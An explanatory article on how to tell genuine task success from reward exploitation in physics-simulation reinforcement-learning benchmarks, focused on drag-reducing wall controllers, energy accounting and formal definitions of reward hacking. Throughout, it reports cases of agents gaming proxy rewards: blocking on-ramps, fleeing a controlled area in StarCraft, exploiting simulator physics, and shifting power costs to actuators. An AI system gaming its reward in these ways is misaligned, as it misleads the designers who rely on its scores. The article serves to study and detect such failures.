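# Distinguishing genuine task success from reward exploitation in physics-based reinforcement-learning benchmarks

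## Rewards, intended objectives and simulators

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and then receives the next state and a number called the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine-learning results, gives the example of a household robot that receives positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The policy is the rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions, and training changes it in whatever way raises the reward. Engineers who work on fluid flow usually call the policy a controller.

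One attempt from start to finish is an episode. For a walking robot it might end when the robot falls; for a flow it is usually a fixed stretch of time. The agent tries to maximise the total reward over the episode, with later rewards counting for less. If $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward function and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, then the value of a policy $\pi$ is

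$$J(\pi, R) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

the average discounted total that the policy collects. The choice of $\gamma$ has practical effects. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Strategies for Reducing Skin Friction Drag* (2022), which trained controllers for flow through a channel, notes that a small value makes the agent look for short-term gains, while too large a value tends to produce an agent that does nothing, because any action risks increasing the drag.

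Learning by trial and error takes many attempts. In *Active Flow Control for Bluff Body Drag Reduction Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents controlled jets on a blunt body to reduce its drag, and one needed about 1,235 episodes to settle even though 65 copies of the flow ran in parallel. Few laboratories could run that many attempts on hardware, so most training happens in a simulator, a program that computes the motion of the fluid or robot from approximate equations of physics. A benchmark is a set of simulated tasks with fixed observations, actions and scoring, which lets researchers compare algorithms on equal terms. *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* (2026) describes FluidGym, a fluid benchmark with four classes of flow.

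### Why physical tasks use proxy rewards

The intended objective is the physical result that the designers want. In flow control, this is usually to save energy. *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* motivates the field with an estimate that Europe could avoid more than 20 million tonnes of CO₂ a year by controlling the airflow around cars. Such a saving depends on the car's total energy use, including that of the control devices.

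The rewards in use measure something narrower than the intended objective. *Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows* (2023) covers one wall of a simulated channel with a grid of agents, each of which observes only the flow above its own patch. All the agents receive the same reward, which is the percentage reduction in wall-averaged friction relative to the uncontrolled flow. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Strategies for Reducing Skin Friction Drag* uses the negative of the friction coefficient as its reward. Neither reward includes the power used for actuation, the controller's physical action on the flow, such as blowing and suction through the wall. Both are proxy rewards, which training maximises in place of the intended objective.

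Dharna and colleagues give two reasons why proxies are often unavoidable. One is that the true goal is sometimes too rare to learn from. Agents almost never win the dungeon game NetHack, so researchers train them on game score, and at a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters. The other is that the true goal is sometimes too hard to write down. Physical tasks often need proxies also because the simulation doesn't supply every quantity in the true goal. It gives wall friction directly, but *Streamwise-traveling waves of spanwise wall velocity for turbulent drag reduction* (2009) points out that the energy used for control can't be calculated without knowing the actuation device.

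A proxy reward is harmless as long as it rises and falls with the intended objective. Reward exploitation occurs when a policy raises the proxy reward in a way that fails to achieve the intended objective or harms it. Researchers also call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

### Two formal definitions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $R$ for the true reward, which expresses the intended objective, and $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy. The pair is *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

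$$J(\pi, \tilde{R}) < J(\pi', \tilde{R}) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi, R) > J(\pi', R).$$

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen then scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, while cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both. Switching from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic raises the proxy score but leaves the house dirtier, so this pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. Now suppose the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom. It still ignores the kitchen, but no reversal is possible, because whenever the proxy ranks one policy above another, the gap is at least 1, and the kitchen is worth at most 1. Leaving something out of the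 reward is safe if the omitted part is too small to overturn any ranking the proxy makes. Actuation power generally has no such limit, which is why omitting it from a drag reward matters.

This definition is too broad, because almost every pair of rewards meets it. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not help. Less trivial unhackable pairs exist only for special sets, such as a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related objection that knowing a pair is hackable does not settle whether the trained policy does well or badly, which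 is what readers of a benchmark result need to know.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tie the definition to the trained policy instead. They start from a base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, some ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind. (Later work, including *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), calls it the reference policy.) A reward $\tilde{R}$ counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits:

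$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{base}}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R} - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)}{\sigma_{R}}\right] = r > 0.$$

Here $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the distribution of those states and actions, the $\sigma$ terms are standard deviations, and $J$ is scaled so that it equals the average reward over that distribution. The whole expression is an ordinary correlation coefficient. Exploitation occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy ends up with less true reward than the reference policy had:

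$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R).$$

Both halves of the definition are needed. Without the first, someone could train an agent on the exact negative of the true reward and call the result exploitation, even though nobody would have considered that reward a proxy. The second half sets a threshold at the reference policy's performance, below which the designer would have done better not to train at all, so a policy that is merely mediocre doesn't count as exploiting the reward.

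One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is negative total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. An agent trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Its true reward was about −57,400 in the simulator's units, compared with −2,280 for the human-like reference policy and about −930 for an agent trained on the true reward. True reward also fell below the reference policy's in their other four environments, including a simulated diabetes patient for whom the proxy put weight on the cost of insulin.

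### Three verdicts on one controller

Consider an invented controller that blows and sucks fluid through the wall of a channel and reports a drag reduction of 30%. Drag reduction is the fractional fall in drag relative to no control. Let the flow rate stay constant, and let the pump need 100 units of power with the controller switched off. With it on, the pump needs 70. The net energy saving is what remains after the actuation has been paid for, and *Streamwise-traveling waves of spanwise wall velocity for turbulent drag reduction* writes it, for constant flow rate, as a subtraction:

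$$P_{\text{net}}(\%) = DR(\%) - P_{\text{sp}}(\%),$$

where $P_{\text{sp}}$ is the power spent on control as a percentage of the original pumping power. The table gives three versions of the controller that differ only in that cost.

| Power spent on actuation | Pump power | Total power | Net energy saving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 71 | 29% | genuine success |
| 10 | 70 | 80 | 20% | overstated success |
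| 35 | 70 | 105 | −5% | exploitation |

If the controller uses 10 units of power, the flow still takes less power to drive overall, but the saving is a third smaller than the headline figure. Only the claim is at fault, and the same controller would be a genuine success if its net saving were reported as 20%. If the controller uses 35 units, the operator would save power by switching it off. The first two verdicts differ by degree, and the boundary between them can't be drawn more finely than the statistical scatter of the measurement. The boundary between the last two is sharp, at least in principle, because it lies at a net saving of zero.

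With no control as the reference policy, the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues classifies the third version as reward hacking but not the other two. It has no separate category for overstated success. Under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, drag and total power are a hackable pair as long as the third version is physically possible, regardless of which version training finds. Their definition also covers cases where optimizing the proxy leads to a worse controller that is still better than no control. For example, a gentler controller that reduces drag by 25% and uses 1 unit of power has a net saving of 24%, while the controller that reduces drag by 30% and uses 10 units has a net saving of only 20%. Training on drag would move a policy from the first controller to the second, but the Laidlaw definition would not count this as reward hacking because both are better than no control.

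In the uncontrolled flow, the proxy and objective also agree perfectly ($r = 1$), because actuation power is zero and pumping power is the total power, but this agreement guarantees nothing about any controller. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on true improvement that gets better as $r$ rises, but it covers only policies that keep to states and actions the reference policy already visits with some probability. A reference policy that never uses blowing or suction visits none of the states and actions that involve them, so the bound does not cover a controller that does use them.

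The numbers in the table are invented but plausible. *Turbulent drag reduction by spanwise wall forcing. Part 2* (2022) reports wind-tunnel experiments in which sideways motion of the wall cut drag by about 24% but produced a net power saving of −40%, which implies that actuation used roughly 64% of the original power. Slower, weaker forcing cut drag by only 9% but gave a net saving of 7%. People chose these settings, so this is not a case of exploitation, but a reward based on drag reduction would favor the first setting by 15 points even though its net saving is 47 points lower. The actuation power was calculated for an ideal actuator without mechanical losses, and a real device would need more. *Drag Reduction and Energy Saving by Spanwise Traveling Transversal Surface Waves* (2019) found that a high drag reduction did not indicate a high net saving for a rippling wall either. Most of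 its cases lost power overall, and the best saved 10%. *Reynolds-dependence of turbulent skin-friction drag reduction induced by spanwise forcing* (2015) had already advised against judging active control by drag reduction alone.

### Where the score and the objective part

The invented controller's reward leaves out a penalty. *Drag reduction or reward hacking?* (Cavallazzi, Pérez-Cuadrado and Pinelli, 2026) describes this problem in two trained controllers, which achieved large drag reductions while the total rate at which the flow turned mechanical energy into heat increased.

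A reward can also be complete and still mislead if the simulator's physics is wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Rewarding forward motion is reasonable, but the simulator allowed a kind of motion its designers had not anticipated.

In the remaining case, the evaluation measures the right quantity, in a sound simulator or even on real hardware, but for too short a time or under too narrow a set of conditions. In an old hardware experiment by Bird and Layzell, retold by Dharna and colleagues, an evolutionary search looked for a circuit that oscillates steadily at 25,000 cycles per second. The scoring sampled each circuit's output for 2 milliseconds, about 50 cycles at the target frequency. One circuit earned a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope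 showed that its frequency wandered rapidly. It had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, and those signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to pass.

Narrow conditions tend to distort results less dramatically. Researchers usually train wall controllers in a small periodic box of fluid, because larger ones require too much computation. Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026) say in *Gradient-free learning of a closed-loop wall controller for turbulent drag reduction* that such controllers lose much of their drag reduction when moved to a larger flow. Their own policy reduced drag by 19.0% in a channel with sixteen times the wall area of its training box, compared with 22.5% for opposition control, a classical hand-designed scheme that blows or sucks fluid at the wall to counter the motion sensed just above it. Further optimisation on the larger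 channel raised the policy's reduction to 25.7%. A score from the small box alone would have overstated how well the original policy worked in the larger channel, but this would not have been a sign of exploitation, because the policy still reduced drag there.

Dharna and colleagues sort their anecdotes into flawed rewards and flawed environments, and concede that the boundary is fuzzy. In physical tasks, flawed evaluation should be a separate category because it has a different remedy. A cost omitted from the reward can usually be calculated from the simulation that produced the score, while a longer run or a larger domain exposes a narrow evaluation. Neither check reliably detects wrong physics, since an energy account computed from wrong forces is also wrong. Detecting wrong physics requires a comparison with something outside the simulator, such as a second simulator or a physical device.

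### What a converged reward curve leaves open

Papers on reinforcement learning usually plot reward against training time. When the curve rises and then flattens, training has converged, which means the algorithm has stopped finding ways to improve the proxy. The three controllers in the table would all level off at 30%, and their curves could be identical, because the plot does not show the quantity that distinguishes them.

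Dharna and colleagues quote Jakob Foerster on early experiments with teams of agents in the strategy game StarCraft II. Rewards were rising, and the researchers thought training was going to plan. When they looked at the behaviour, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the learning system controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over and fought the battle competently.

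Checking the true objective early in training is not enough either. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the typical course of exploitation, in which the true and proxy rewards rise together at first, then the true reward drops while the proxy keeps rising. They also cite earlier experiments in which the drop was sudden. A policy that passed an energy check halfway through training may fail it at the end.

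An agent that scores poorly on both the proxy reward and the intended objective has failed to learn rather than exploited the reward. One agent in *Active Flow Control for Bluff Body Drag Reduction Using Reinforcement Learning* converged after 1,235 episodes to a policy with a fairly low reward, because it had only partial measurements of the flow and no memory to make up for them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Active Flow Control in Experiments* (2020), which uses two small rotating cylinders to reduce the drag on a larger body, the agent in one run never found a suitable policy for the second cylinder, and the drag stayed high. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise lists failures of exploration (the agent never tries the actions that would have led to a high reward) separately from reward hacking, simulator bugs and overfitting to a single scenario.

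High scores reached by strange means are harder to judge. Krakovna and colleagues contrast two cases. A robot arm, rewarded for the height of the bottom face of a red block, flipped the block over instead of stacking it on a blue one. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts thought was a mistake but that helped it win. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell good ones from bad. That is too pessimistic for drag reduction. Once the designers have said that they want to spend less total power, a pattern of blowing is a valid solution only if it lowers the total, whether it looks bizarre or elegant.

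An agent's actions are a poor guide to whether it has succeeded, because zero actuation can accompany either success or failure. In the blunt-body study, the best agent stopped vortex shedding behind the body, and its jets then faded to nothing because the calmed flow needed almost no further push. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Strategies for Reducing Skin Friction Drag* warns about an overcautious agent whose actuators also end up idle, but in that case the drag is the same as it would be without actuators.

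## Turbulent channel flow: drag reduction paid for by power through the wall

The standard test case for wall controllers is fluid flowing between two long parallel plates. A pump supplies the pressure gradient needed to keep the flow rate constant. Less friction at the plates reduces the required gradient, and this decrease is the drag reduction. To save computing time, the simulations in this section include only the lower half of the channel, with a solid wall at the bottom and a symmetry plane at mid-channel.

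Turbulent flow has more friction than smooth flow mainly because of a self-sustaining cycle of eddies close to the wall. Vortices lying roughly along the flow push fast fluid toward the wall and lift slow fluid away from it. The slow fluid forms long streaks, which become unstable, break up and regenerate the vortices.

Engineers describe this region in wall units. The unit of velocity is the friction velocity $u_\tau = \sqrt{\tau_w/\rho}$, where $\tau_w$ is the friction force per unit area of wall in the uncontrolled flow and $\rho$ is the density. The unit of length is $\nu/u_\tau$, where $\nu$ is the kinematic viscosity, and the unit of pressure is $\tau_w$. The half-channel height in wall units is the friction Reynolds number, $Re_\tau$. It is about 180 in the studies below, which is low enough for a simulation to resolve the eddies directly. *Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent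 drag reduction in channel flows* considers direct resolution essential, because a policy trained on a flow with modelled small eddies could exploit the model's errors. Resolving all the eddies does not prevent a policy from exploiting a reward that measures the wrong quantity.

The controller blows fluid in through some parts of the wall and sucks it out through others. The two must cancel at every instant, since otherwise the wall would add fluid to the channel or remove it. Opposition control, the usual baseline, senses $v$, the velocity away from the wall, at a fixed height above each point. If $v_s$ is the sensed value, the wall velocity $v_w$ at that point is

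$$v_w = -\alpha\,(v_s - \langle v_s\rangle).$$

The angle brackets denote an average over a plane parallel to the wall, and subtracting it makes the net mass flow through the wall zero. The factor $\alpha$ is typically 1. In later formulas, $x$ runs along the flow and $y$ away from the wall. The wall blows where a vortex pushes fluid down and sucks where a vortex lifts it. The best sensing height in early work was about 10 wall units, and the studies below mostly use 14 or 15.

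Learned controllers have reduced drag by much more than this baseline. *Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows* reports a 43% reduction in a minimal channel, which is just large enough to sustain turbulence, and 30% in a larger one, beating opposition control by about 20 and 10 percentage points. Its agents could blow or suck fluid through the wall at up to $u_\tau$ with no penalty for the power used.

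### Three faults in a learned controller

In *Drag reduction or reward hacking?*, Cavallazzi and colleagues trace the failures of such controllers to three faults.

One problem is how training assigns credit among the many agents that control the wall. The usual way to make their blowing and suction cancel is to subtract the average output from every agent's output. With 256 agents, if one raises its output by 1, blowing increases by 255/256 at its own patch and decreases by 1/256 at every other patch. If all 256 raise their outputs by 1, nothing changes at the wall. The action at each patch therefore depends on all the agents, and the learning algorithm can no longer attribute a change in the reward to a particular agent. A differentiable projection fixes this by making the subtraction part of the policy, so that training can account for its effect on every output.

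The policy also had no memory and chose each action from the current sensor readings alone. The cycle of streaks and vortices is slow compared with the interval between actions, and one reading doesn't show whether a streak is growing or decaying. Cavallazzi and colleagues replaced the policy with a recurrent one, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, and let each agent sense a wider area. The group's follow-up, *Gradient-free learning of a closed-loop wall controller for turbulent drag reduction*, describes a policy of this type in detail. Each patch observes the three-by-three block of patches centred on itself, along with its own previous action, and the memory consists of 64 numbers.

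The remaining fault is the reward, which counted only the pressure gradient. An identity that the follow-up uses to analyse friction helps to explain how a policy can exploit this. Written for the wall friction $\tau$ of a half-channel of height $H$, with viscosity $\mu$ and average flow speed $U_b$, it is

$$\tau = \frac{3\mu U_b}{H} + 3\rho\int_0^1 \left(1-\frac{y}{H}\right)\left(-\langle u'v'\rangle\right)\,d\!\left(\frac{y}{H}\right),$$

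where $u'$ and $v'$ are the fluctuations along the flow and away from the wall. The first term is the friction of smooth flow at the same flow rate. The second is the extra friction from eddies that carry momentum down to the wall. A controller can shrink the second term by weakening the vortices, which may take very little power. It can also force a motion through the wall that carries momentum the other way. The pump's load then falls because the actuators have taken over some of its work, and a reward based on the pressure gradient scores the two methods alike.

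The two degenerate controllers of Cavallazzi and colleagues reduced drag but raised total dissipation, the rate at which viscosity produces heat. Over a long run the flow stores no energy, so all the power that enters it leaves as heat. The rise in dissipation therefore means that the pump and the wall together put in more power than the pump did alone. Both controllers count as exploitation because switching them off would save power. The follow-up describes the failed policies from this line of work as memoryless and saturated, meaning that the actuation sits at its permitted maximum or minimum most of the time.

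The repaired controller, trained with a reward that accounts for the true wall power, reduced drag by what Cavallazzi and colleagues call a conservative 17%. The saving is real but unimpressive, since opposition control, a control law from 1994, reduces drag by 22.5% in the follow-up's larger channel at the same Reynolds number. If the two figures are comparable across channels, the learned controller did worse than opposition control once the reward counted wall power correctly. A policy of this family beat that baseline on drag only after the follow-up's further optimisation.

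### The energy account, step by step

Wall power is the rate at which the actuation does work on the fluid through the wall. To see where it enters, start with the equation of motion for the fluid velocity $\mathbf{u}$, with the pump represented by a uniform force $f$ per unit volume:

$$\rho\left(\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial t} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla\mathbf{u}\right) = -\nabla p + \mu\nabla^2\mathbf{u} + f\,\mathbf{e}_x.$$

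Multiplying each term by the velocity turns forces into powers. Integrating over a box with wall area $A$ and height $H$ then gives the rate of change of the kinetic energy $E$:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = f\,U_b\,A H + \int_{\text{wall}}\left(p\,v_w + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho v_w^3\right)dA - D.$$

The first term on the right is the pump's power. The integral is the power that enters through the wall, with $v_w$ positive for blowing, and $D$ is the dissipation. Viscosity adds no power at the wall because the fluid there does not move along the wall, which by conservation of mass makes the wall-normal gradient of $v$ zero.

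The kinetic energy of a statistically steady flow neither grows nor shrinks on average, so $dE/dt$ drops out of a long time average. Dividing by the volume leaves the account that Cavallazzi and colleagues use in the follow-up:

$$\varepsilon = P_p + \frac{W_w}{H}, \qquad P_p = f\,U_b, \qquad W_w = \langle p\,v_w\rangle.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the total expenditure per unit volume, $P_p$ is the pumping power and $W_w$ is the wall power per unit area. The follow-up has a minus sign in the last expression, which is correct if $v_w$ is positive for fluid leaving the channel. The cubic term is the kinetic energy that the blown fluid carries in. It was only 4% of the wall power for the follow-up's refined controller.

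Because blowing and suction cancel, adding a constant to the pressure leaves $\langle p\,v_w\rangle$ unchanged. The wall power is therefore a covariance,

$$W_w = r\,\sigma_p\,\sigma_v,$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_v$ are the standard deviations of wall pressure and wall velocity and $r$ is the correlation between them. Blowing into high pressure costs power, and so does sucking fluid out where the pressure is low. In the opposite arrangement the fluid does work on the actuators. If actuation and pressure are uncorrelated, the two cases cancel and the net wall power is zero, however hard the wall blows.

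With a subscript 0 for the uncontrolled flow, the earlier formula for net energy saving becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon_0-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_0} = DR - \frac{W_w}{H P_{p,0}},$$

since at constant flow rate the pumping power falls by exactly the drag reduction.

This account can also be checked against the dissipation calculated from velocity gradients inside the simulated flow. Dissipation should equal pumping power plus wall power, so a mismatch means that a power input is missing or that the numerical error is large. The match is never perfect in practice. For the refined controller, the follow-up reports that the balance of forces along the channel was off by 1.5%.

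### Where the saving would disappear

The follow-up gives a pumping power of $3.03\times10^{-3}$ for the refined controller at a drag reduction of 26.1%, in units where $U_b$, $H$ and $\rho$ equal 1. The uncontrolled pumping power must then have been

$$P_{p,0} = \frac{3.03\times10^{-3}}{1-0.261} = 4.10\times10^{-3}.$$

The uncontrolled friction velocity, which the follow-up lists as 0.0640, gives the same answer. Without control, the pumping power per unit area is $u_\tau^2 U_b = 4.10\times10^{-3}$. Drag reduction saves $1.07\times10^{-3}$ of this, so a wall power equal to 35% of the remaining pumping power would cancel the saving.

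The measured wall power was $6.9\times10^{-6}$, about 155 times smaller. Counting it reduces the saving from 26.1% to 25.9%, so this controller is a genuine success by a wide margin. Even if the true wall power were 100 times larger, the controller would still save power overall.

In wall units, uncontrolled pumping power per unit of wall area is $U_b/u_\tau$, or about 15.6, so a 26.1% saving is about 4.1. If every patch of wall blows or sucks at the full limit of $u_\tau$, the saving disappears when the part of the pressure that opposes the actuation averages 4.1 times the wall friction. A saturated controller could plausibly reach that level, while the refined controller was far below it, with a typical wall velocity of about $0.22u_\tau$.

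### Why the cube of the amplitude is a poor charge

Some flow-control papers estimate the wall power from $|v_w|^3$ alone, counting only the kinetic energy of the moving fluid. If the velocity limit is $u_\tau$, then $\tfrac{1}{2}|v_w|^3$ cannot exceed 0.5 in wall units, which is 3.2% of a pumping power of 15.6. Any drag reduction above 3.2% would therefore count as a net power saving, even if the controller ran every actuator at its limit all the time.

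For example, suppose half of a wall blows at $u_\tau$ and the other half sucks at $u_\tau$, with pressure 5 wall units above average on one half and 5 below on the other. If the blowing is on the high-pressure half, the actuators supply 5 units of power, or 32% of the original pumping power, so a controller that reduces drag by 26.1% increases total power use by about 6%. If the blowing is on the low-pressure half, the actuators receive 5 units. An estimate of actuator power based on the cube of the velocity amplitude is the same in both cases, and would give the first controller a net saving of about 23%.

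Penalising amplitude can still be useful in training. *Drag reduction or reward hacking?* lists a reward based on true wall power among its repairs. The group's follow-up instead keeps the full energy account for evaluation and trains on drag reduction minus penalties for outputs that are large, have a nonzero average, or change abruptly in time or between neighbouring patches. Cavallazzi and colleagues argue that the covariance gives the agents little guidance because it is a single number for the whole wall and barely responds to any one patch. The penalties are meant to keep the search among smooth, unsaturated controllers, for which drag reduction and net saving are nearly the same. Because the training reward doesn't measure power, the separate evaluation is essential.

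### Five controllers with their power bills

In *Explainable deep reinforcement learning reveals energy-efficient control strategies for turbulent drag reduction*, Tonti and Vinuesa (2026) compared four learned controllers with opposition control and reported the actuation power for each. They trained the policies in a small channel with 256 agents, then ran them in a larger channel from 50 starting flows not used in training. The agents sensed the flow 15 wall units above the wall and could blow or suck fluid at speeds up to $u_\tau$.

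The four policies differed only in their reward. For one, the reward was the negative of the wall friction. The other three used rewards based on SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of a neural network's input contributed to its prediction. For these, Tonti and Vinuesa first trained a network to predict some property of the flow a short time ahead. They then used SHAP to estimate how much each point of the velocity field contributed to that prediction, and rewarded the policy for making the contributions small everywhere. The idea is that a region which strongly influences future friction contains an eddy worth suppressing. Because the SHAP calculation would have been too slow to run at every control step, they used a second network to approximate it.

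The predicted property was the velocity field for one policy and the friction for another. For the last policy, Tonti and Vinuesa merged two networks by averaging their internal weights, with 80% from the friction network and 20% from the wall-pressure network.

| Controller | Drag reduction (%) | Actuation cost (%) | Net saving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP reward, friction and pressure | 34.44 | 0.43 | 34.01 |
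| SHAP reward, friction | 34.12 | 2.76 | 31.36 |
| SHAP reward, velocity | 33.20 | 3.02 | 30.18 |
| Wall-friction reward | 31.94 | 5.90 | 26.05 |
| Opposition control | 23.05 | 0.15 | 22.90 |

The learned policies are within 2.5 points of one another on drag reduction, but the power they use through the wall differs by a factor of almost 14. Drag reduction alone overstates the success of the policy trained on wall friction. That policy leads opposition control by 8.9 points on drag reduction, but by only 3.2 points after accounting for power. The smaller lead is probably still real, because results varied by about 2 points between starting flows, and averaging over 50 starts reduces the uncertainty to a few tenths of a point. That uncertainty does not include how much a second training run with the same reward would differ.

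The combined reward contains no term for power, so it is as much a proxy as wall friction is. Tonti and Vinuesa chose the 80–20 mixture because it had the highest net saving among those they tried, which may slightly overstate its benefit, but even the worst mixture saved 32.1%. They attribute the low power use to "pressure-gated actuation", in which the policy acts mainly where the wall pressure is close to average. The policy trained on wall friction alternates rapidly between its limits at wall pressures anywhere from −30 to 30 wall units. With pressures on that scale, the break-even value of about 4 seems easy to reach.

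Gentler blowing explains only part of the combined policy's lower power use. This can be checked roughly from the table, where Tonti and Vinuesa split the power into pressure work and kinetic energy. The kinetic part falls from 0.14% under the wall-friction reward to 0.02% under the combined reward. Since it scales with the cube of velocity, typical velocities must be roughly half as large. The pressure part falls by a factor of 14, from 5.76% to 0.41%. Halving the velocity accounts for a factor of about two. The remaining factor of seven has to come from lower pressures at the active patches or a weaker correlation between pressure and velocity, which supports their explanation.

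Their account includes $p\,v_w$ only where the product is positive, whereas Cavallazzi and colleagues add up positive and negative contributions. In the earlier example, suppose the blowing and suction were unrelated to the pressure, so that the product was +5 on half of the wall and −5 on the other half. The signed sum would be zero, but the positive part alone would average 2.5 over the whole wall, or 16% of the original pumping power.

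Counting only the positive part can therefore never lower a controller's reported power input, so the net savings in the table are lower bounds as far as this choice is concerned. This method is also closer to how a real device would behave, since few actuators could recover energy from fluid that pushes through them. But Tonti and Vinuesa describe the result as the net energy input to the flow, when it is the gross input. It no longer has to equal the dissipation minus the pumping power, so it can't be used to check the energy balance. The two groups' net savings are not directly comparable, even at the same Reynolds number. Both methods also assume actuators without mechanical losses.

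Rewards that ignored actuation power produced a controller with a net saving of 26% in one study and controllers with a net loss in the other.

### What no controller can save

At a given flow rate, no pattern of blowing and suction can bring the total power below that of smooth, laminar flow without control. Bewley proved this limit on the net saving for a channel in 2009, and Fukagata, Sugiyama and Kasagi proved it the same year for straight ducts of any cross-section. *A fundamental limit on energy savings in controlled channel flow* (Floryan, 2022) extended it to flows driven by moving walls.

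The proof follows from the energy account. Write the controlled flow as the laminar flow plus a deviation $\mathbf{q}$. Total power equals dissipation, which depends on the square of the velocity gradients, so it splits into a laminar part, a part from $\mathbf{q}$ and a cross term. The cross term is zero because $\mathbf{q}$ adds nothing to the flow rate and has no motion along the channel at the wall. In a volume $V$ this leaves

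$$\varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\text{lam}} = \frac{\mu}{V}\left\langle\int|\nabla\mathbf{q}|^2\,dV\right\rangle \ge 0.$$

Any departure from laminar flow requires extra power, whether turbulence or the controller causes it, so the best a controller can do is make the flow laminar and then switch off.

The first term of the friction identity gives the laminar friction, which is $3(U_b/u_\tau)/Re_\tau$ of the turbulent value, or about 26% at $Re_\tau = 180$. The largest possible net saving is therefore about 74%. *Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows* gives 73.9% and calls it an upper bound on drag reduction, but the theorem limits only the net saving. Floryan cites studies in which blowing and suction held drag below the laminar level. The wall power used must have been at least as large as the extra saving.

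A reported net saving above 73.9% must therefore contain an error or come from too short a measurement, since the theorem applies to long averages. A drag reduction above 73.9% is possible, but it implies a minimum wall power, even if the paper reports none. At 80%, the wall power must be at least 6.1% of the original pumping power. This test is easy to apply but weak, because a controller that cuts drag by 40% and uses 45% of the original pumping power for actuation would pass despite increasing total power use by 5%.

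Other kinds of control may be exceptions to this limit. Floryan shows that combining blowing and suction with sideways wall motion could in principle beat the laminar flow if the wall moves faster, on average, at points of suction than at points of blowing. He knew of no active controller that had done so. The learned controllers in this section use only blowing and suction, so the limit applies to them.

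### Policy-DRIFT's 49%

*Policy-DRIFT* (Mahajan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest drag reduction among these studies, 48.95%. Its method separates the reward from the policy. A generative model, trained on snapshots of uncontrolled and controlled flow, proposes a realistic state for the flow to reach a moment later. A second network predicts the reward of candidate states and shifts the proposal towards states with higher predicted reward. The policy then learns only to bring the flow close to the proposed state.

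Mahajan and colleagues describe 49% as approaching a theoretical upper bound of more than 50%. The 50% figure comes from a 2001 computation by Bewley, Moin and Temam, in which a controller with complete knowledge of the flow made it laminar. One controller's result doesn't rule out a better controller. A score of 49% is possible, since it is well below the proven limit of 73.9%.

In one variant of the method, which applied the nudge after each step of the generative model instead of before it, the predicted drag reduction of the proposed states rose to 100%. Sustaining zero friction would require wall power equal to at least 26% of the original pumping power, and these states had no such supply because they existed only as the model's output. Mahajan and colleagues recognised them as physically unrealisable and called the result reward hacking. The 48.95% drag reduction reported for the policy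 does not have this problem because it comes from a full flow simulation.

The energy figures from Mahajan and colleagues are harder to interpret. They report 37 times less actuation energy than a policy trained on wall friction, but they measure this energy as $\tfrac{1}{2}\langle|v_w|^3\rangle/u_\tau^3$, which leaves out the pressure. They also subtract it directly from the drag reduction, although the energy is in units of $u_\tau^3$ and the drag reduction is a fraction of the pumping power. Converting the energy to a fraction of the pumping power means dividing it by about 16. The policy trained on wall friction has a drag reduction of 42.1% and an actuation energy of 0.369, so direct subtraction leaves a net saving of only 0.052. After conversion, its actuation energy is only about 2.4% of the pumping power. The reward therefore penalizes kinetic energy too heavily and omits pressure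 work, which can be much larger.

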